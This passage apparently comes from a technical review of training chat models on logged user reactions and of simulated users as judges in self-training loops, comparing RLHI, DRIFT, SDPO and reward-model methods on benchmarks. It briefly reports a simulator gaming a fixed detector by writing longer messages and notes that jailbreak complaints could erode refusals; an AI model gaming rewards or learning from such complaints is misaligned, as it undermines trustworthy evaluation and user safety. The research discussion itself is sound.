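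The other step dealt with refusals. When a user had rejected or corrected a reply, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the reply was a justified refusal of a harmful request. This corrected only 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the final dataset, but it had a large effect on the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on the labels. When a request was harmful, the reward model preferred a refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. However, the corrections also reduced how often it preferred a helpful answer over a refusal on harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

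After removing the remaining neutral messages, Peng and colleagues had 186,000 labelled replies. Based on the 29% increase, about 55,000 of these labels are positive. That is far more than praise alone could account for, since their first analysis found 17 negative messages for every positive one. Some of the extra labels come from the relabelled neutral messages, and others from the broader category of positive engagement.

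The instructions also allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the quality of the reply when a message was unclear, and to label the reply 3 if it seemed excellent or 1 if it seemed poor. Those labels reflect the model's rating of the reply, not the user's reaction. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so it's hard to say how many of the labels are based on users' reactions.

To check the labels, the researchers read 100 of them and found little noise. They also built a test set of 948 replies from conversations they had held back, and their reward model was better than conventional ones at identifying which replies had positive labels. This test is partly circular because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels. The researchers had also removed negative labels they thought reflected personal taste, which made the test cleaner than real feedback.

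The best evidence comes from outside benchmarks, in which other people decided which of two answers was better. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the larger of the paper's two models scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while several others scored above 90%. The labels clearly contain information about quality, though some of it may have come from gpt-oss-120b. To isolate the information that came from users, an experimenter could repeat the labelling without the instruction to judge unclear cases by the reply, though the dataset would be smaller.

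## Does training on logged reactions improve a model?

The labels that Peng and colleagues extracted from WildChat contain some information about quality, so training on them could improve a model. Several research groups have tried this or something similar, and most of the resulting models scored higher than before. It is less clear how much the users' feedback contributed, because the training usually drew on other sources of improvement too, such as a stronger model or a reward model. In most direct comparisons, the same training without the feedback achieved most of the gain.

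All of these experiments reuse old conversations. The people who wrote the prompts and complaints never used the retrained models, so the experiments have to test for improvement with benchmarks, most of which use a language model as the judge.

### Imitating replies that users liked

The simplest method is to train on logged replies that users approved of. When LMSYS tried this in 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that open-model answers that users had upvoted made worse training data than answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Training on either set still raised the starting model's MT-Bench score by about two points, from 3.95 out of 10. The votes may have contributed little to that gain, because the starting model was a version of Llama 2 without any chatbot training, and almost any decent set of conversations teaches such a model to answer questions. The experiment didn't include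 a run on randomly chosen answers from open models, which would have shown what the votes added.

Liu and colleagues trained models on praise and criticism together, with mixed results. They used KTO, which trains on single answers marked good or bad, and marked each answer by whether the user had praised or criticised it. Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, hardly changed on MT-Bench, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M data. Mistral-7B started much lower and improved with WildChat data, from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench and from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench.

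Training on logged replies thus seems to help a model that is worse than the chatbots that wrote them, and can harm a better one. This also fits the damage that Kleine Buening and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on WildChat's replies. Nearly any model that an experimenter would now choose as generation 0 is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it would gain little from imitating the logged replies.

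### Rewriting replies that users criticised

Users complain much more often than they praise, and they often explain what they wanted when they complain. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, use these explanations in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In one of its two variants, the model revises answers that users criticised and learns to prefer the revisions to the originals. The training prompt also includes a persona, a summary of up to five preferences that a language model infers from the user's earlier messages. For the landlord email, the persona might include a preference for short, polite messages.

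The fairest comparison is with a model trained on new answers written without the old answer or the feedback. On conversations from held-back WildChat users, the feedback helped most with opening requests. The model trained with feedback beat ChatGPT's original replies 57.0% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the model trained without feedback and 36.3% before training. On later requests, the two trained models differed by only 4 points. This is encouraging because the method is meant to teach the model to answer well before a user complains.

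The advantage of training with feedback nearly disappeared on standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for answer length. The score rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with feedback and to 34.7% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the score rose from 21.3 to 51.2 with feedback and to 50.0 without it.

Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 50 pairs of answers each. The participants preferred the model trained on feedback to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. This confirms that the model improved, but the reported human comparisons don't include the model trained without feedback. The participants were also judging other people's conversations, a weakness that Jin and colleagues criticise in paid annotation.

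They tested reasoning separately, with the simulated users who point out the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%:

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | Mathematics | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 44.9% | 50.1% |

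The largest gain was in science, although the model had trained only on mathematics. This experiment had no run without feedback, so it's hard to tell how much the comments helped. The comments were also unusually reliable, because the simulated users took them from human annotators who had checked every step. Real users make mistakes and often don't know which step is wrong.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with less favourable results. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones they were training, write new answers for 20,000 conversations per run. In one run the conversations were random, and in the other two the user had criticised the reply. GPT-4o-mini saw the old reply and the criticism in only one of these. They then fine-tuned the smaller models on the new answers, repeating each run five times. These are the average scores with WildChat data:

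| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

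Using the feedback gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three runs on WildBench. With LMSYS-Chat-1M data, it improved Vicuna's MT-Bench results, made no difference to Mistral's, and again hurt both models on WildBench. Choosing conversations in which users had complained didn't reliably help either, and random conversations did as well or better in every WildBench comparison.

A reward model also usually gave higher scores to the answers written without feedback. When its input included only the original WildChat request, the answer written with feedback scored higher 9% of the time. Adding the user's criticism to the input raised this to 44%.

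The landlord email suggests a reason. Suppose the user's follow-up message is "say that it's been broken for two weeks". A good rewrite mentions the two weeks, but the training example pairs this rewrite with the original request, which doesn't mention them, so the model may learn to invent such details. Feedback about a general fault, such as excessive length, doesn't cause this problem, because the model could have avoided the fault from the start. It would be sensible to separate these two kinds of feedback before training.

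DRIFT, the multi-round method of Wang and colleagues, trains a model to prefer a new answer it writes over the logged reply. The model normally sees the user's complaint when it writes the new answer, but Wang and colleagues also tried hiding the complaint and the logged reply. After two rounds on the full dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.7 on WildBench with the complaint and 51.0 without it, up from 48.7 before training. The complaint's content therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

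Users still contributed to both versions by identifying bad replies, but their complaints may not be essential. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores answers from several models without any users involved. The best WildBench gain for the 7B model was 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 with the users' complaints, and for a 14B model it was 4.2 points, compared with 3.3. Much of DRIFT's benefit could come simply from contrasting a newer model's answers with worse ones. A run that used random WildChat replies as the rejected answers would test this directly.

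### Learning from the follow-up message directly

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), compares how likely the model finds each token of a reply before and after it sees the user's follow-up message. In the second case, the prompt includes the follow-up, describes it as a future message and instructs the model to use it as a guide. If x is the conversation up to the reply and o is the follow-up message, each token gets this score:

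score = log π(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. This is meant to make the model respond as it would if the user's follow-up were in its input, even though the follow-up is no longer there.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.50 without the complaint and 0.60 with it. The score is log(0.60 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.18, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. If the probability of "water" falls from 0.40 to 0.02, its score is log(0.02 ÷ 0.40), or about −3.00, and training strongly discourages it. Training on a single complaint can thus encourage one part of a reply and discourage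 another, which a rating for the whole reply can't do.

Uninformative messages also have little effect under this method. If the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the second question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the scores are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a small set of examples, though some unrelated messages produced slightly positive scores.

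SDPO can be run on a log without new answers, preference pairs or a reward model, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes in using it as a baseline. The drawback is that it makes every comparison partway through another chatbot's reply, which the model being trained might never have started.

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which gave them about 50,000 replies with follow-up messages. They tested four models before and after training. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a word limit.

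| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, preference-trained | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

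The only clear drop was for Qwen3-4B on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. The same model had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have inflated that model's results. Most of the other changes are small, and the table has no margins of error, so a gain of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

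Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 14,000 random WildChat conversations raised its AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 when the conversations came from WildFeedback. The random conversations also lowered its score on the difficult prompts by 0.6 points. SDPO can therefore work with unselected conversations, but selecting those that contain feedback helps.

These gains are smaller than RLHI's, but they have fewer alternative explanations because the training used no stronger model or reward model. The experiments still lack an important control, which is to pair each reply with a follow-up message from a different conversation. This would test whether the gains depend on what the user actually wrote.

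The theoretical argument for SDPO provides weaker support. The proof that SDPO maximises the user's unstated reward relies on idealised assumptions. One is that the model, on seeing the user's follow-up, favours replies that would have made that follow-up more likely. Taken literally, this would favour "YES, water is wet", since that reply provokes the complaint. The proof avoids this by also assuming that users tend to write messages that go with high rewards, which doesn't describe complaints very well. In practice, SDPO probably works because the model interprets complaints correctly and follows the instruction to use them.

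SDPO had a much larger effect when simulated users had fixed tastes. For a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. The feedback was unusually consistent, and Qwen3-8B both wrote it and judged the results. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues emphasise this kind of personalisation and don't mention the WildChat benchmarks.

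Learning directly from complaints could also make a model less safe. A user whose jailbreak has failed may complain about the refusal, and SDPO has no way to detect that the complaint is unjustified. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up message, but didn't test this. Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT for safety and found no meaningful increase in successful jailbreaks or toxicity after two rounds.

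### Training a reward model on reactions

Most logged prompts have no useful follow-up message. A reward model can extend the training to these prompts by scoring new answers to them.

In the second variant of RLHI, Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to score answers with each user's persona as context, then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 20.9% to 77.9%. A version trained without the personas reached 77.0%, and the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard. Nearly all of the improvement on these benchmarks therefore came from the reward model, which had been trained on conventional preference data.

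Personas made a bigger difference on the held-back WildChat users. A judge preferred the answers of the model trained with personas to ChatGPT's on personal fit 61.0% of the time, against 52.7% for the version trained without them. In this test the model saw only the current conversation, not the persona, so some of the gain may come from tastes that most users share. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious, professional tone and 77.1% preferred clearly structured answers. The judge also summarised each user's preferences with the prompt the researchers had used in training, which probably favours their method.

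Peng and colleagues used the reactions to train the reward model itself. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7 out of 4. Comparisons between two answers are more reliable when their scores are further apart. On a standard test, the reward model picked the better answer in about 78% of all pairs, and in 87% of the half with the largest gaps. An acceptance filter could therefore leave out prompts whose best and worst answers score almost the same.

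Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned to prefer the best to the worst. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard rose most, by about 8 points each. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn something useful from logged reactions. However, they built theirs on Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3 model behind ArmoRM, and some of the judgement in the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, so it is still uncertain how much of the improvement came from users' reactions.

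### Why do the results differ?

The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. Feedback helped most on Jin and colleagues' own test, which measures how well answers suit particular WildChat users, and much less on general benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. WildBench prompts average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench. An experimenter who used only WildBench could reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only MT-Bench.

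Response length also affects the scores. DRIFT raised the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, and the warm-up on 491 examples had already raised it to 42.1%. Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 20.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in Jin and colleagues' experiment and 33.1% in Peng and colleagues'.

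Quality filters seem to matter more than any other part of the method. Jin and colleagues' model gained 17.7 points on standard benchmarks with filtering and 3.3 without. Their filters removed poor revisions and prompts that looked unclear. Liu and colleagues had no comparable check on the rewritten answers, and the model that selected their conversations often mistook ordinary messages for feedback. These weaknesses could explain why feedback hurt their models. They don't show that users were responsible for RLHI's gains, because the rewrites from scratch went through the same kind of filtering and did almost as well on standard benchmarks.

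The strength of the model that writes the new answers matters too. GPT-4o-mini was so much better than Mistral-7B that training on its answers to random conversations raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points, and users' complaints could hardly add much to that. A self-training loop has no stronger model to write the answers, so feedback might be more valuable there. But feedback on old replies might become less valuable as the model improves. DRIFT raised the WildBench score of Gemma-3-12B, the strongest model that Wang and colleagues trained, by only 1.0 point in the first round, and nearly all of that gain was gone after the second.

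The training method may account for another part of the difference. Jin and colleagues found that preference training worked better than fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, because the model also learned what to avoid. Liu and colleagues used only fine-tuning, on their rewrites.

Two of the studies found that drawing data from more users helps. With the amount of data held constant, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues' reward models improved when the data came from ten times as many users. More users also make more varied requests, so the benefit may not come from the reactions. Either way, an experimenter with a limited budget should take a few conversations from each of many users.

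It may also help to have the model write new answers as it trains. When Peng and colleagues had the starting model write all the answers before training, the average score rose by only 0.5 points, compared with 4.5 when the model wrote new ones throughout training. The first version used four answers per prompt and the second used eight, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The result is still relevant to a self-training loop, which also collects a whole batch before each round of training. Smaller batches and more frequent rounds might work better.

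Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own users, but their experiment used fixed data and couldn't test this. Repeated training may also cause problems that don't appear in a single pass. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), models trained with a form of SDPO on a succession of reasoning datasets got significantly worse when the data changed, and reordering the datasets only partly prevented it. Those models saw correct solutions instead of users' messages, so the result may not carry over to chat logs, where the feedback is less reliable but the requests are more varied.

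## How well can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A simulated user can write the user's next message and judge the model's last answer in a self-training loop, but it may do one well and the other badly. For the landlord email, a simulated user might type "ok but shorter pls", as a real person might, yet give a top rating to a letter that never mentions the heater. Another might notice the missing heater every time but complain about it in three polite paragraphs, unlike a typical user.

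*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. Of the 16 simulators in its main results, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but its writing style was the least like theirs. A simulator therefore needs more than realistic messages to work as an acceptance filter.

### Two ways to make a simulated user

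The easy way to simulate a user is to prompt an assistant model to play one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues use a typical prompt. They give the model a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and instruct it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stop once it has a satisfactory answer. This needs no human data and works with any capable model. But developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and cooperative, and the models tend to stay that way despite the instructions.

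The other way to simulate a user is to fine-tune a model on the users' side of a chat log. The best-known example is UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues built from WildChat. UserLM learns to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. It also learns to produce an end-of-conversation marker where the real user left, so a conversation with three user messages supplies four training examples. The training set had 343,951 English conversations, which supplied about a million examples.

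A model trained in this way is hard to steer towards a chosen task. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o summarise the general aim of each conversation, called the intent, and put the summary at the start of every example. For the landlord email, the intent might be "get help with a message to a landlord about a repair". They kept the intents vague because a model given every requirement in advance can simply repeat the list.

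Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what real users write. It is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM's perplexity was 14.9 without the user's intent and 7.4 with it. The assistant version of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a perplexity of 36.3 even with the intent. Training UserLM from the base version of Llama also worked better than training it from the assistant version.

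Six further tests compared UserLM with a prompted GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the chat when the real user did (0 to 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
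| Staying in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and would like the answer. GPT-4o usually dropped the user role and answered its own question. None of the six tests measures how well the simulator judges answers.

Naous, Laban and colleagues then had each simulator ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 mathematics and coding tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so there is no human result to compare it with. UserLM also left out about a quarter of the information in the task and often added requirements, such as a particular function name. These changes may have caused some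 of the assistant's failures.

A newer model reduces this problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM-2.0, which was trained with reinforcement learning to convey the task's requirements and to fool a detector of simulated users. A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and fooled at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the next best simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the task but fooled a detector in only 10.2% of its conversations.

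The detector needed retraining every 25 steps because, against a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The same could happen with any fixed filter in a self-training loop. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which a judge's score and written criticism both guide the simulator's training.

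### Does a more realistic user train a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues tested simulators by what they are for. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The basic role-player wrote every user message from a prompt.
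- The seeded role-player started with a real opening message from WildChat and wrote the rest.
- The persona role-player also started with a real message, and played a randomly chosen type of user, such as an impatient one or one who makes frequent typos.
- The fine-tuned simulator started with a real message and continued as a model trained on WildChat's user turns.

Each conversation ran for up to five turns. Two other language models then scored it from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average was the assistant's reward. A training run took about 600 GPU-hours and 100,000 simulated conversations.

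For the final test, 283 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of the comparisons against the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

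Participants often said the role-player's assistant gave stiff replies full of bullet points. They found the other assistant's replies more personal and attentive to context, though sometimes too long.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a simulator's realism matters, because real people judged the result. But they tested only the weakest role-player, which also wrote its own opening messages. WildBench's checklists, marked by different judges, give a fuller comparison:

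| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Seeded role-player | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Persona role-player | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points and personas for another 1.1, which leaves 3.8 for fine-tuning. The gap in the human study might therefore have been smaller if the comparison had used the persona role-player instead of the basic one. Suh, Raj and colleagues also seem to have trained each assistant only once, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

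The fine-tuned simulator's assistant beat the basic role-player's by 10 to 13 points in creative writing, role play and editing, but the two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding. For tasks with a correct answer, the assistant's ability to solve the problem probably matters more than how well it responds to the user.

Larger role-players didn't help much. The persona role-player's assistant met 57.7% of the requirements, and a newer role-player with 32 billion parameters raised this to 59.2%, which wasn't a significant gain. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. A more capable assistant model playing a user may write more fluently without writing more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' habits more accurately.

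The researchers also tested every trained assistant with every simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest each time, even with role-players it had not encountered in training. To see whether this would hold for later users, they fine-tuned another simulator on the conversations that WildChat-4.8M adds to the original dataset. With this new simulator, the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 out of 100, compared with 76.8 for the one trained with the persona role-player and 73.0 for the one trained with the basic role-player. The result is encouraging, but both fine-tuned simulators were built with the same method from conversations on the same website, and the judges that scored the assistants also supplied the rewards in training.

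For a self-training loop, the most important detail is that the simulated users only wrote messages, while separate judges decided which conversations were good. The judges also saw a summary of the user's intent, which the assistant never saw. A language model had written this summary after reading the whole logged conversation, including the user's later requests. A company that filters its own conversations could produce such summaries too, but only after users had explained themselves. The experiment shows that realistic simulated users produce better training conversations, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a good answer.

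### How do simulated users differ from people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of real and simulated users. They used τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent.

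The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. The agent completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Simulators tended to give their details at once, and when something went wrong they often tried a different approach where a person would have got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns were short messages, compared with 29.0% for people, and it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.

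After each conversation, the customers rated the service. GPT-5.1, a roughly average judge, rated the quality of the conversation more generously than people did. Its ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% overall. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A filter based on the overall rating would therefore accept more answers than people would, but a filter based on a narrow question about task completion might not.

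τ-bench also has a program that checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. People disagreed with it surprisingly often. They considered 70.6% of its failures successful, and 33% of its successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this is due to flaws in the benchmark and to the program's inability to recognise alternative solutions. A customer also can't see the database, and may leave happy with a booking that the agent got wrong.

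The study's index combines behaviour, task success and ratings, and a score of 100 means perfect agreement with people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM scored 62.0, partly because it struggled with the detailed instructions and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's own findings made GPT-5 mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

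τ-bench is a long way from WildChat, so a comparison on WildChat itself is more relevant to this kind of loop. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how each user made requests, gave context and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

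Two sets of real users with similar goals diverged from each other by 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. The best simulators for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, diverged from real users by about 0.25. For writing, UserLM came closest, at 0.41, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.47. On coding tasks, Gemini reproduced requests for alternatives and corrections of errors fairly well, but it missed the curt, businesslike style of many real users and added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that they rarely wrote.

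Part of this gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-122B, a much better model. Real users might also have been more cheerful with a better assistant. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each coding conversation reduced the divergence slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23.

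Simulators can also draw on knowledge that the real user lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the user had stated an opinion. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged their opinion than when it didn't. This difference was far smaller for the main GPT simulator, which often only restated its request. Whether it objected depended mainly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users, and a prompt that limited the simulator's knowledge also helped.

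A simulated user with more knowledge than real users will filter out errors they would miss, which is useful for improving a model. But an experiment that imitates a deployment loop needs a simulated user that misses the errors that real users miss, because those determine which failed answers a company would mistake for good ones.

### Do simulated users criticise and praise at realistic rates?

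Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tried to combine both jobs in one model. Before each message, their simulator produces an assessment called a latent evaluation state. It contains a rating, the simulated user's thoughts, a note on whether the assistant followed instructions, and a reaction (criticism, praise or neutral). If the reaction isn't neutral, the assessment also includes a few words of feedback, such as "missing JSON format". The assistant sees only the message that follows.

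Real users didn't write down their assessments of the chatbot's replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed 238,636 of them from WildChat conversations, including the message the user wrote next. It labelled 14.15% of the reactions as criticism, 1.26% as praise and 84.59% as neutral. These rates are plausible because they are close to what Peng and colleagues found using a strict definition of criticism. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to produce both the assessment and the user's next message.

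The simulators were tested on 9,484 turns from held-out conversations, and Gemini classified each simulated message as criticism or not. When the 12-billion-parameter simulator criticised an answer, the real user had done so too 92.6% of the time. But it criticised only 60.3% of the answers that real users had criticised. Overall, it criticised about 65% as often as real users did (60.3 / 92.6). The simulators of the other two sizes criticised about 60% as often.

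The researchers chose half of the test conversations because they contained criticism, so the test set had far more of it than normal. If the 12-billion-parameter model made errors at the same rates on ordinary WildChat traffic, it would criticise about 109 replies in 1,000, while the real users would criticise 142. Only about 85 replies would be criticised by both. The model's overall rate of criticism would therefore be somewhat too low, and its choice of which replies to criticise would be less accurate than that rate suggests.

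Nobody knows whether the simulator praises at a realistic rate. Praise was so rare (132 of the 9,484 turns) that the researchers merged it with neutral reactions in this test, so a simulator that thanked the assistant after every answer could have received the same score. This is a serious gap for an acceptance filter that relies on thanks, especially as Mehri and colleagues found excessive gratitude in a prompted simulator.

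The private assessments didn't improve the timing of criticism. Gemma models fine-tuned only on users' messages timed it slightly better, and a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Gemini's result may be inflated, because Gemini also produced the labels and classified the messages. Prompted Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were barely better than chance. The largest criticised about 70% of all answers, including 73% of those that real users had criticised.

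The ratings matter more for a filter, and the researchers compared them with real users' ratings of the assistant in 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, a dataset of mathematics tutoring and document writing. The trained simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the users', where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Prompted versions of the same models reached 0.24 to 0.34. For document writing, which is closest to the landlord email, the trained simulators reached only 0.27 to 0.34. Such ratings are somewhat informative, but they will often rank the wrong answer first.

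In this experiment, a simulator trained to write only a rating before its message rated answers more accurately than one that wrote a full assessment, and it was better at choosing which answers to criticise. However, its messages were less like real users' messages. An experimenter could use one model to write the messages and another to judge the answers, but this would take more computation.

The training results also qualify those of Suh, Raj and colleagues. The assistant met 40.5% of WildBench's requirements when a prompted Gemma model played the user and supplied the ratings, compared with 41.4% with the trained simulator, and some of that small difference could be chance. These conversations were short and started with a real message, so an unrealistic simulator had less opportunity to mislead the assistant.

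Gemini was also instructed to base its ratings only on what a normal person could notice at a glance, such as format or a missing part of the answer. The simulator therefore learned to overlook factual errors that users would overlook. Experimenters who need correct answers have to check them another way.

### What should a filter pass before it enters a loop?

Many tests of realism miss the faults that matter most to a filter, so a high score doesn't show that a simulated user can stand in for a real one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by making them approve broken work, forget requirements or favour one agent. Three existing sets of tests each detected only five or six of the ten faults. All three missed the favouritism and gave higher combined scores to simulators that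 approved broken work than to undamaged ones. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, though they had designed those tests with such faults in mind.

Before starting a loop, an experimenter should therefore make several checks of the filter itself:

- **Count false acceptances on answers with known outcomes.** Suppose the filter accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of failed ones. If the model succeeds on 60% of prompts, 23% of the accepted answers are failures. If it succeeds on 20%, the figure is 64%. The experimenter should therefore report the filter's two acceptance rates separately, for easy and hard prompts.
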